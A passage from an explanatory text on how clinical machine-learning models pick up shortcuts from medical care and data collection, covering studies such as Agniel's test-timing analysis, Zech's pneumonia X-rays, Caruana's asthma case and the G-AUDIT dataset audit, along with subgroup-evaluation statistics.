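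Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much such traces reveal. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict who would be alive three years later. One of their examples is the white blood cell count, which rises with infection and can fall with some cancer treatments. The share of patients who survived depended heavily on when the doctor had ordered the test:

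| Result | Timing | Alive after three years |
|---|---|---|
| normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| too high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| too low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| normal | less than a day after the previous count | 78.9% |
| too high | at least a year after the previous count | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal test result at 4 am had worse outcomes than patients with an abnormal one at 4 pm, because most patients whom doctors see in the middle of the night are very sick.

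The researchers repeated the comparison for other laboratory tests. For each test, they built one model from the result and another from the timing (the hour, the weekday and the interval since the patient's previous test of that kind). Both models also used age, sex and race. For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved predictions of survival over age, sex and race alone. The timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of those tests. For 233 of the 272 tests they examined, whether a doctor ordered the test at all was associated with survival. An order usually went with a higher risk of death, but for 22 tests, including cholesterol, it went with a lower one. Doctors at these hospitals typically ordered those 22 tests at routine check-ups.

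Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, using one laboratory test at a time. A model that also included a patient's diagnoses and drugs would gain less from the hour of the test. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day, so doctors' decisions don't explain all of the effect. For most tests, the best model used both the test result and the timing. The study is strong evidence that the correlation is in the data, but it doesn't show how much any particular clinical model relies on it.

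The researchers think the timing carries useful information, because it reflects a doctor's judgement of how ill the patient is. Whether a model should use it depends on the model's purpose, as with first-day treatments.

The broader of these links will probably hold at other hospitals, since doctors everywhere test very ill patients more often and at odd hours. The details vary more between hospitals, and Agniel and colleagues note that a model built on them might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied. Zech and colleagues make the same distinction for images, warning that models relying on common medical practice, such as placing chest drains, "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility".

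In the two-cue example, a second hospital that starts treatment equally early would produce the same counts. External validation there would seem to confirm the model, because it would keep its high score while still missing every untreated patient. To expose the shortcut, an auditor has to examine the untreated patients separately, or remove the trace of treatment from the input and see whether the prediction changes.

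### Where the cases come from

Combining data from different hospitals can create a correlation that exists at none of them. Researchers who need many examples of a disease often collect data on ill patients from one place and on healthy patients from another, as in several early COVID-19 X-ray datasets. Any difference between the two places that shows up in the data then predicts the label.

Zech and colleagues isolated this effect with an experiment. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, each half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every group 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of these cases between the two hospitals differed from group to group. They trained a network on each group and tested it on new X-rays from both hospitals and on the X-rays from Indiana.

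| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Networks trained on more lopsided splits appeared to do better on their own hospitals, but only the balanced network did about as well in Indiana as on its own hospitals. The Indiana figures rest on the same 39 cases as before and their margins of error overlap, so the study does not prove that lopsided data made the networks worse there. The gap between the two columns, which would mislead a developer, is much better supported.

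This link disappears in any test set from a single hospital, even one that supplied training data. That is why the original pneumonia network's score fell from 0.931 to 0.805 and 0.733 when the researchers tested it on each hospital separately. An auditor can make the same check without new data. An external dataset is a less reliable check if its ill and healthy patients also came from different sources.

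Rules that exclude incomplete records can skew a dataset towards sicker patients. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared the amount of data in the records of 10,000 patients who had received an anaesthetic with their general health, as anaesthetists rate it on a standard scale. Patients in class 4, who have a life-threatening illness, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1. Researchers who require a minimum number of results therefore exclude mainly healthy people. If they apply the rule to the ill patients but take the healthy ones from a source without it, a model can tell the two groups apart by how full their records are. Sick people probably have fuller records at most hospitals, so this correlation is more likely to persist in external validation than one that depends on a hospital's identity.

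### What the label records

The outcome that developers want to predict is often missing from the record, so they train the model on a close substitute that the hospital does record. The model then learns to predict the substitute, which includes learning the effects of factors that influence the substitute but not the intended outcome.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a misleading correlation in a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The program predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But cost also depends on access to care. If one of two equally ill people has trouble getting to a doctor and goes half as often, that person's care costs less, and a program that predicts costs perfectly will rank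 that person as less in need.

Black patients in the United States have had worse access to care, and less money is spent on them at the same level of illness. At any given risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, the bias cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half.

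The causes of this problem extend beyond one hospital. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the program as typical of an approach used across the industry, and access to care is unequal throughout the American system. A test at another American hospital would also use cost as the label, so the program would pass. The researchers exposed the problem by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness, a different measure of the same patients' health. An auditor who has only the label the model was trained on cannot make that comparison.

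Many clinical labels have a milder form of this problem. As Agniel and colleagues point out, a diabetes code carries the date of diagnosis, which may be long after the disease began. A model trained on such codes to predict the onset of diabetes partly predicts who will soon see a doctor.

Labels can also differ between the hospitals in one dataset. In Zech and colleagues' data, the program that read Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, while the labels from the NIH and Indiana were stricter. Mount Sinai's patients were also sicker, since most of its X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Both differences widened the gap between the pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2%, but the researchers could not tell how much each contributed. Even in the experiment's balanced group,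 where the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the "pneumonia" label did not mean quite the same thing at both.

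## Why held-out tests and error analysis miss them

Developers usually judge a finished model by its score on the internal test set and then review its mistakes. These checks are good at finding a model that has learned too little, but they often miss one that relies on correlations created by medical care, because those correlations are in the test cases too.

### What an internal test measures

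An internal test estimates how well the model will do on future cases from the same source, so detecting chest drains improves the model's score on the test just as it did in training. Adding test cases makes this estimate more precise but doesn't change what it estimates. Cross-validation, which tests on each part of the data in turn after training on the rest, has the same limitation because the drains appear in every part.

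Many clinical models are never validated on external data. A review, *The Application of Machine Learning in Sports Medicine*, found that 96% of the studies it covered relied mainly on internal validation. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models for heart surgery, notes that external validation is uncommon in machine learning studies of this kind.

Some shortcuts raise the test score, as the trace of treatment does in the two-cue example. In other cases, a model that uses only the medical evidence would score just as well as one that uses the shortcut, so the score gives the developer no reason to prefer either.

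### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed used to set the network's initial weights, then determine which of these models the developer gets.

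Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate

β − 1/D,

where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. With β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days, the growth rate is 0.2 per day, and it is also 0.2 with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the early weeks equally well. But in the standard model of an epidemic, 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and only 4.5% with the second.

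To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of a model that differed only in the random seed or another small detail. After checking that the copies scored similarly on the ordinary test, they ran stress tests, each of which probes a particular aspect of a model's behaviour. If the copies differ much more on a stress test than on the ordinary one, the behaviour it probes depends on those small details in a way the ordinary test does not detect.

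One of the models detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the eye. The researchers trained ten copies and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between copies on these 287 images than on the 3,712 images of the standard test set, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for the greater variability of results from small test sets (p = 0.007). They also compared the calibration of two copies, which is how closely the predicted risks matched the actual share of patients with the disease. The two copies' calibration was nearly identical on the four familiar types of camera but markedly different on the new one.

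The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions seemed to differ more in accuracy on some skin types than overall. D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin types among the images to check whether chance could explain this. The p-values were 0.29, 0.54, 0.03 and 0.42 for types II to V, so only type IV stood out. With four independent comparisons, at least one p-value this low would appear by chance about 11% of the time. They call the result exploratory.

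Their kidney experiment is more useful to an auditor because it tests for particular cues. The model uses health records to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose the condition from a blood test, which most patients have in the morning as part of a broad routine panel. Patients who need closer monitoring may have extra tests at other times, often with a smaller panel. The timing and choice of tests therefore reflect a doctor's concern, like the test timings that Agniel and colleagues studied.

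The researchers used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to train and test 15 versions of the model, with five seeds for each of three network designs. On the ordinary test, all 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct. The researchers then shifted the patients' records to a different time of day, and in a further test also deleted the blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and the versions' scores spread further apart, especially with both changes. In two versions that differed only in their seed, the risk estimates changed substantially, but far more in one than in the other. Most of the decisions that flipped did so in only one of the two versions.

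Not all of this sensitivity is a fault, because kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests contain some medical information. But in a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time stamps scored just as well on the ordinary test, so developers could apparently have removed them without lowering the score.

A fourth experiment varied the inputs instead of the seed. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, and developers often keep one variant from each cluster of closely correlated ones. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each with a different selection of variants. The scores were about equally accurate for the British participants they were developed on, but their accuracy varied far more for participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups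 was 0.135, so choosing the score that did best on the British test set would have done little to improve accuracy for the other group.

Models with statistically indistinguishable performance can give the same patient different answers, even when the camera and hospital stay the same. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 models for each combination of five kinds of medical image and four network designs. All but two of these 1,000 models were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their group. Yet the share of images whose diagnosis depended on which model was used ranged from 1.2% for one network design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Some breast ultrasound models still differed in accuracy by up to 16%, a difference that could be statistically insignificant only on a small test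 set.

An auditor can retrain a model with several seeds and look at where the copies disagree. But this can miss shortcuts that raise the score, because every copy is likely to learn them. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all 50 copies got wrong in the same way. Copies can also agree on the right answer because they share a shortcut, so their agreement doesn't show that they use the medical evidence.

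### The asthma and pneumonia case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a shortcut that every accurate model of the data would be expected to learn. In the mid-1990s, a large American project set out to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Cooper (1997) compared eight methods for the task, including neural networks, logistic regression and a program that learned if-then rules. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight.

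The rule-learning program was less accurate, but people could read its rules. One was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Doctors knew that these patients were in danger and usually admitted them directly to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients with pneumonia. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

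A low predicted risk for asthmatic patients was therefore correct as long as they kept getting intensive care. But the prediction was meant to help decide whom to admit to hospital. A hospital that followed it might have sent asthmatic patients home because earlier ones had survived, even though they had survived because of the treatment.

The internal test could not reveal the danger because every outcome in it followed the care the patient actually received. Caruana (2022) points out that learning the pattern improves a model's test score. He considers such a model good for a health insurer but thinks it needs to be repaired before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Testing at another hospital would probably have confirmed the pattern too, because doctors elsewhere also have reason to treat asthmatic patients with pneumonia aggressively.

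The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. It could have retrained them without asthmatic patients or removed asthma from the inputs, but it rejected the networks because nobody could read them to find out what else they had learned. For example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care. The team chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

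Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They used a readable model that adds up a separate risk curve for each of 46 features and for ten pairs of features. It was more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.843. The model again learned the asthma pattern, and it also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that this is also because these patients get earlier and more aggressive care.

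The 1990s team had missed both patterns, even though it had rejected the networks for fear of such surprises. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, AAAS's summary of a later talk by Caruana, the old network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody noticed because the rule-learning program had not produced a rule about it.

The explanation for the asthma pattern is convincing, but the 2015 paper gives no figures on how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care or what happened to those who did not. If some asthmatic patients did better because they came to hospital earlier, part of their lower risk was already present when they arrived. The right weight for asthma cannot be determined from these data, so correcting it is a matter of clinical judgement.

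### What error analysis leaves out

In an error analysis, developers collect the cases the model got wrong, group them by attributes such as age or scanner, and ask clinicians what they have in common. This works badly for finding shortcuts because a shortcut mostly produces correct answers. Suppose 5% of the asthmatic patients died, compared with 11% of all patients. A model that gave each asthmatic patient a 5% risk would be well calibrated for that group, and the group would contribute fewer unexpected deaths than other patients. Even a developer who examined the asthmatic patients separately would conclude that the model worked especially well for them.

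Developers can group errors only by attributes that someone has recorded. The 46 features in the pneumonia data include asthma but not intensive care, so nobody could use them to compare asthmatic patients who received intensive care with those who did not. Image data have the same problem. Zech and colleagues' data, for example, had no column recording whether an image's black and white were reversed.

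Sometimes the recorded values are misleading. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant that their heart rate was normal or had not been measured. The data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues noticed this because the model's risk curve for heart rate had an odd shape. Grouping errors by heart rate would have put nearly all patients in one group, and people reviewing the errors might not have noticed anything strange.

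Even when reviewers find a pattern, they can easily invent a medical reason for it, and a reviewer in a hurry might accept the first plausible explanation without looking further. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement at around 65 may have changed people's activity, their insurance or their willingness to see a doctor. For the second jump, they suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump may not be real. Risk also appears to fall after 100, which they suggest may be because the model fitted noise or because people who live that long are unusually hardy. They present these explanations as guesses and propose training on another sample to see whether the jump at 86 persists.

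Reviewers are also less likely to question a pattern that fits what they already believe. The asthma rule attracted attention because it contradicted medical knowledge. If treatment had made a real risk factor look twice as dangerous as it was, the rule would have seemed sensible, and probably nobody would have investigated it.

### Separating the cue from the disease

An auditor can find out whether a model relies on a cue by testing the model on ill patients without the cue, healthy patients with it, or the same patient's data with and without it. An internal test set usually contains some of these cases, but they are the minority, so errors on them have little effect on the model's average performance.

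Each family of tests has to supply this comparison in its own way:

- A dataset audit checks how often the cue and the disease occur separately, and whether anything other than the medical evidence predicts the label.
- A subgroup evaluation compares the model's performance on cases where the cue and the disease go together with its performance on cases where they do not.
- A distribution-shift test uses data from a place or period in which the link between them is weaker, absent or reversed.
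- A perturbation check changes the cue in the input, leaves the signs of disease alone and measures the change in the output.
- An inspection of the model's internals looks for values that represent the cue separately from the disease, and tests whether changing them alters the prediction.

Hospital records sometimes lack the patients needed to test a correlation. To learn how dangerous pneumonia is for asthmatic patients without intensive care, researchers would need records of enough similar patients who did not receive that care, and withholding it to create such a group would be unethical. In the pneumonia project, people caught the problem because they could read the model's rule linking asthma to lower risk and knew how doctors treated asthmatic patients.

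## Auditing the dataset before the model

The pneumonia team found its dangerous asthma rule only after training a model. A dataset audit can start earlier because it needs only the inputs, the labels and any attributes recorded for each case, such as age, hospital or scanner. It ranks these attributes by how much a model could gain from using them as shortcuts, so developers know which to test first.

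*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, by Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (2025), describes a dataset audit called G-AUDIT. G-AUDIT measures an attribute's utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and its detectability, which is how well a model can read the attribute from the input. An attribute needs both to be a dangerous shortcut. For example, an image model can't exploit the hospital where an X-ray was taken if the hospital leaves no mark on the image, even if the hospital predicts the disease well.

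### Utility

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before anyone looks at the attribute. H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

In the two-cue example, half of the patients are ill, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Illness is present in 90% of patients with the trace of treatment and 10% of those without it. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits in both groups, so the trace has a utility of 0.53 bits. The medical sign agrees with the label in 80% of cases, so it leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty and has a utility of 0.28 bits. These remaining uncertainties equal the losses of the trace-only and sign-only models, because the uncertainty a cue leaves is the lowest loss a model can reach using that cue alone. The trace therefore ranks above the sign, but the calculation does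 not identify which of the two is medical evidence.

G-AUDIT considers one attribute at a time, so it can miss combinations. In Geirhos and colleagues' pictures of stars and moons, each shape appeared only in two opposite corners. Horizontal and vertical position together determine the label, but each has a utility of zero on its own, because knowing only that a shape is on the left, or only that it is at the top, doesn't help to identify it.

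### Detectability

G-AUDIT measures detectability by training surrogate models to predict the attribute, rather than the disease, from the input. The auditor divides the data into parts and holds out each part in turn while training a surrogate on the rest, so every case receives a prediction, Â, from a surrogate that was not trained on it. Detectability is MI(A;Â), the mutual information between the true attribute, A, and these predictions.

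A surrogate can predict an attribute that the image does not show by recognising the disease and guessing the attribute from that. Suppose the images in the two-cue example show the sign but not the trace. The trace is present in 74% of patients with the sign and 26% of those without it, so a surrogate could use the sign to guess correctly 74% of the time whether the trace is present. The trace's detectability would be 0.17 bits, even though it is invisible. Among ill patients alone, 90% have the trace whether or not they have the sign, so the sign no longer helps the surrogate predict it. When the disease causes the appearance of the image, G-AUDIT therefore conditions on the label, which means training a separate surrogate for each label value.

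Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method. They assigned skin images a made-up attribute that was more common among malignant cases, leaving the pixels unchanged. When the link to malignancy was strong enough, networks predicted the attribute well above chance. Once the researchers conditioned on the label, every confidence interval for detectability included zero.

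Pooling the predictions of the separate surrogates before computing the mutual information, as Drenkow and colleagues describe, can make an invisible trace seem detectable. A surrogate trained on ill patients may predict the trace for everyone, and one trained on healthy patients may predict it for no one. The pooled predictions then match the label, and the trace gets a detectability of 0.53 bits. *Data AUDIT* avoids this by measuring the information with the label held fixed. For an invisible attribute, the error can't exceed the attribute's utility, so it matters little where utilities are low.

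Conditioning on the label does harm when the input describes causes of the label, as when a model predicts death from a patient's first day in intensive care. Suppose half of the patients have wounds, half have an infection, the two are unrelated, and anyone with either dies. Among the patients who died, everyone without wounds had an infection, compared with half of those with wounds. A surrogate trained only on deaths could therefore use signs of infection to predict wounds, even though the two are unrelated across all patients. Statisticians call a variable with two causes, like death here, a collider. For such tasks, G-AUDIT trains its surrogates on all patients together. If the causal direction is unclear, the auditor can run the audit with and without conditioning and compare the results.

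### A worst-case loss

Drenkow and colleagues use a synthetic marker to estimate how much a model's performance could fall, which utility and detectability don't show. The marker is impossible to miss, such as a watermark in a fixed position, an extra word in a note or an extra column in a table. They start with a marker that matches the label in every case, then reverse it in some cases to lower its utility, and train a clinical model at each level of utility. They test each model twice, once with the marker following the training pattern and once with it pointing to the wrong label in every case. The difference in AUC between the two tests approximates the worst-case loss for a real attribute with the same utility.

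In the two-cue example, the reversed test would give the trace to every healthy patient and no ill ones. The model that uses both cues would score every healthy patient above every ill one, and its AUC would fall from 0.954 to 0. A real loss would be smaller, because no hospital treats only its healthy patients. The estimate also assumes that the real attribute is as easy to detect as the watermark.

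### Skin images, notes and intensive care

Drenkow and colleagues first audited ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with malignancy as the label. They rescaled both measures so that 0 is the value expected by chance and 1 indicates a perfect relationship.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
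| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size ranked above every property of the patient. The surrogates could not measure the original size directly, because the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions, and the researchers think size and year are proxies for the camera or the clinic. The utilities are small. As a rough guide, when half the cases are positive, a yes-or-no cue with a utility of 0.05 bits agrees with the label only 63% of the time. At the same level of utility as the year and image size, the synthetic marker still lowered models' AUC by about 0.2 in the worst case. The researchers did not test how much a model loses when the year or image size stops predicting malignancy.

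Skin colour was fairly detectable but had no utility, so using it would do little to help a model predict malignancy in this collection. The model could still work worse on some skin colours, for instance because its training data included few examples of them. The researchers also left out images with any missing attribute, so the audit could not show whether missing values themselves predict malignancy.

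Their second dataset had 5,201 short passages from medical notes at Johns Hopkins. The task was to decide whether a word stigmatised the patient. For example, "claims" can be stigmatising when a doctor writes that a patient claims to brush their teeth, but not in "insurance claims". Clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex for language about patients' compliance and about their appearance or demeanour. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that learned to recognise the specialty could still treat groups of patients differently. It is unclear whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label, so the researchers measured detectability under each assumption and found only small differences.

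The third audit covered 34,386 intensive-care records and a model that uses the first 24 hours of data to predict death. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. A missing temperature, for example, appeared in the input as a negative number, which any model can detect. Ventilator use and drugs that raise blood pressure, such as norepinephrine, were also highly detectable. A synthetic marker with the same utility as some attributes lowered an average model's AUC by up to 0.2 in the worst case. Missing values, ventilator use and drugs reflect the care patients received, so a clinician has to decide whether they are acceptable for the model's purpose.

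### A workflow for structured records

*Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An, 2026) proposes a broader workflow for tabular records. It checks for under-represented groups, proxies for a sensitive attribute such as race, suspicious values or gaps, and changes over time. The proxy check would use mutual information and correlation to compare each variable with the sensitive attribute, whereas G-AUDIT's utility compares each variable with the label.

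The researchers have not yet carried out much of the workflow. Their main dataset covers 101,766 American hospital encounters of people with diabetes. They did not check it for proxies because the final thresholds for that check were unavailable, and they could not check for changes over time because the data did not include the year or hospital of each encounter.

Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An compared two models that predict readmission within 30 days. One used ordinary training, and the other added columns for missing values and weighted patients to correct the racial mix. The second model narrowed the largest gap between racial groups in the share of patients flagged, from 0.206 to 0.124. But its AUC was slightly lower (0.640 against 0.648), and the ratio of the lowest to the highest sensitivity among racial groups fell from 44% to 29%. On synthetic insurance claims, the gap in flagging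 widened from 0.693 to 0.730. The added columns may also give the model a new shortcut, because they are the kind of cue that G-AUDIT found highly detectable in intensive care. The results are weak evidence for the workflow, especially because the paper gives two different sizes for the same test set.

### Does the ranking predict harm?

Pavlak and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the ranking, from artefacts they planted in skin images. They trained models on 36 combinations of artefact and strength of correlation, then reversed the correlation in the test set. Their detectability test flagged 32 of the 36. The four it missed all involved a mild form of image compression that made no practical difference to the models' AUC. Artefacts with higher utility were associated with larger drops in performance. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones were associated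 with larger drops, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. This is good support for using both measures, but natural attributes may behave differently from planted ones, and the team was testing its own method.

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) independently tested the part that concerns detectability in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*. They studied 11 combinations of a dataset and a patient attribute. The AUC for predicting the attribute from the image ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. In each training set, they relabelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy, as if doctors had missed their disease. They compared ten models trained on these labels with ten trained on the original ones.

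When the AUC for the attribute was below 0.9, the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy as the attribute became easier to detect, while the other group was mostly unaffected. This fits the idea that a model can apply a separate rule to a group only if it can distinguish that group. However, all six combinations above 0.9 were chest X-rays and all five below it were skin or retinal images, so other differences between the collections could explain part of the result.

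Low detectability doesn't guarantee safety either. Jones and colleagues show mathematically that when a model cannot tell the groups apart, the damage from false labels spreads across all of them, so a comparison between groups won't reveal it. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of mammograms, found that group size and detectability had distinct effects when labels were biased, but G-AUDIT's two measures don't include group size directly.

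An attribute can also rank high in the audit without the model using it. In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026), a classifier detected a real artefact in synthetic data for training language models, but there was no measurable difference in reliance on it after training. Similarly, the data for Brown and colleagues' acne model had a large age gap, but the evidence that the model used age as a shortcut was weak.

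A weak surrogate can cause the opposite error. In *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, Shao (2026) swapped the evidence between questions in language tasks to test whether models use it. In one task, a simple word-based model did no worse after the swap, which suggested that the evidence was irrelevant. But the accuracy of four stronger networks fell by 26 to 37 percentage points. Low detectability may likewise mean only that the surrogate was too simple, and Drenkow and colleagues suggest using several models of varying complexity.

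### Can it find what nobody anticipated?

The best example is HAM10000, a collection of skin images from two sites. Pavlak and colleagues ranked the source of the image as the greatest concern, ahead of skin colour, rulers and ink marks. As far as they knew, nobody had documented this risk. The dataset already recorded the source, and the audit showed that it deserved attention. The researchers left age, sex and location on the body out of the ranking because these are clinically relevant, a medical judgement that can't be made by calculation.

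Drenkow and colleagues claim more than this when they write that their procedure would automatically have enabled the detection of watermarks and chest drains. It could have done so only if a column recorded which images contained them. Their audit of ISIC 2019 did not rank rulers, which earlier work had identified as a possible shortcut, because rulers were not among the attributes it covered. The procedure also could not have directly found the reversed black and white in Zech and colleagues' X-rays, but a column for the hospital department would have pointed towards it, with high detectability and very little utility.

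Even when the relevant column exists, mistakes in it can hide a problem. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) matched identifiers to find pathology slides that appeared in both training and test data. This search would miss slides whose barcodes had been removed or changed, so the overlap it found is a minimum.

Auditors can lengthen the list of attributes with little effort, because a computer can read the size and compression of every image file, the hour of each test, and the number of missing values in every record, whether or not anyone suspects them. A made-up attribute is also worth adding as a control, as *Data AUDIT* did, because detectors can raise false alarms. *ShortKit-ML* ran 12 shortcut detectors on artificial data that contained no shortcut, and three of them raised an alarm every time.

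## Evaluating subgroups, recorded and unrecorded

A subgroup evaluation tests the clinical model itself, whereas a dataset audit only ranks attributes by how useful they could be as shortcuts. The auditor divides the test cases by an attribute, such as the scanner or the patient's sex, and measures the model's performance in each group. This is simple if the attribute was recorded. Otherwise, the auditor has to add the missing labels by hand or use an algorithm to search for groups of similar cases on which the model fails.

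### Splitting the cases by a cue

For the model that uses both cues in the two-cue example, splitting the 2,000 patients by the trace of treatment gives these results:

| Patients | Ill | Healthy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| with the trace | 900 | 100 | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.80 |
| without the trace | 100 | 900 | 0% | 100% | 90% | 0.80 |
| all | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.954 |

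The model flags every patient with the trace and nobody without it. Within either group, only the medical sign can separate the ill from the healthy, so the AUC drops to 0.80, the same as for the sign alone. The pooled AUC is higher because in 81% of the pairs of ill and healthy patients, only the ill patient has the trace, and the model ranks all of those pairs correctly.

An auditor could still overlook the problem, because the two groups have the same accuracy and AUC, and in both the predicted risks match the actual share of ill patients. Only sensitivity and specificity differ. The fall from the pooled AUC to the AUC within each group is another warning, since a model that used the sign alone would score 0.80 on both measures.

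Some auditors calculate the AUC for a subgroup differently, by comparing the ill patients in each group with all the healthy patients. Here, that gives 0.98 for ill patients with the trace and 0.72 for those without it. This method reveals the gap, but its results are not comparable with an AUC calculated within each group.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the hospital does with the prediction. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, choose measures for three kinds of clinical model by asking which mistake does the most harm. A sepsis alarm does the most harm when it misses a case, because every hour's delay in treatment matters. They would therefore compare the share of missed cases between groups at a fixed alarm rate, since staff start to ignore a system that raises too many alarms. A model that predicts readmission also does the most harm when it misses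 someone, but its users can tolerate more false alarms, which take up staff time over several days and don't interrupt an emergency.

For models that predict death in intensive care, Roy and colleagues compare calibration between groups, including in the part of the probability range where it is worst. Doctors may use the probability itself when they discuss the goals of care with a family, so predicting a 60% risk when the true risk is 40% does harm even if the model ranks the patients correctly. In the simulated data, the calibration error in the worst part of the range averaged 0.341, about five times the average over the whole range.

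### How large a gap an audit can detect

A model that finds 18 of a subgroup's 20 ill patients has a sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The interval would be much narrower with 2,000 ill patients. (When patients have several images each, the auditor should calculate the interval from patients, because images of one patient are not independent.)

Before running a comparison, an auditor can estimate the smallest gap in sensitivity that it is likely to detect. Roy and colleagues use a standard approximation for this. With a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, it is

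smallest detectable gap = 2.80 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the expected sensitivity and n is the number of ill patients in the smallest group. Healthy patients don't count towards n because they add nothing to an estimate of sensitivity.

Suppose the expected sensitivity is 80% and the auditor wants to detect a gap of 10 percentage points. Solving the formula for n gives 251 ill patients in each group. In Ramadan and colleagues' Boston data, death occurred in 2% of admissions. If the outcome is that rare, each group needs about 12,600 admissions. Detecting a gap of 5 points takes four times as many. With only 30 ill patients in the smaller group, the smallest detectable gap is 29 points, so a model could miss a much larger share of ill patients in that group without the audit reliably detecting it.

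Testing many attributes creates the opposite risk, that of a false alarm. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one is 64% even if the model treats all groups alike. A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged comparisons. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × (its rank ÷ the number of comparisons). That comparison and all those before it count as significant. With 20 comparisons, the cutoff is 0.0025 for a lone finding and 0.01 for the fourth of four. An auditor can also reduce the number of comparisons by choosing them in advance, for instance from the top of a dataset audit's ranking.

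### How an audit fails silently

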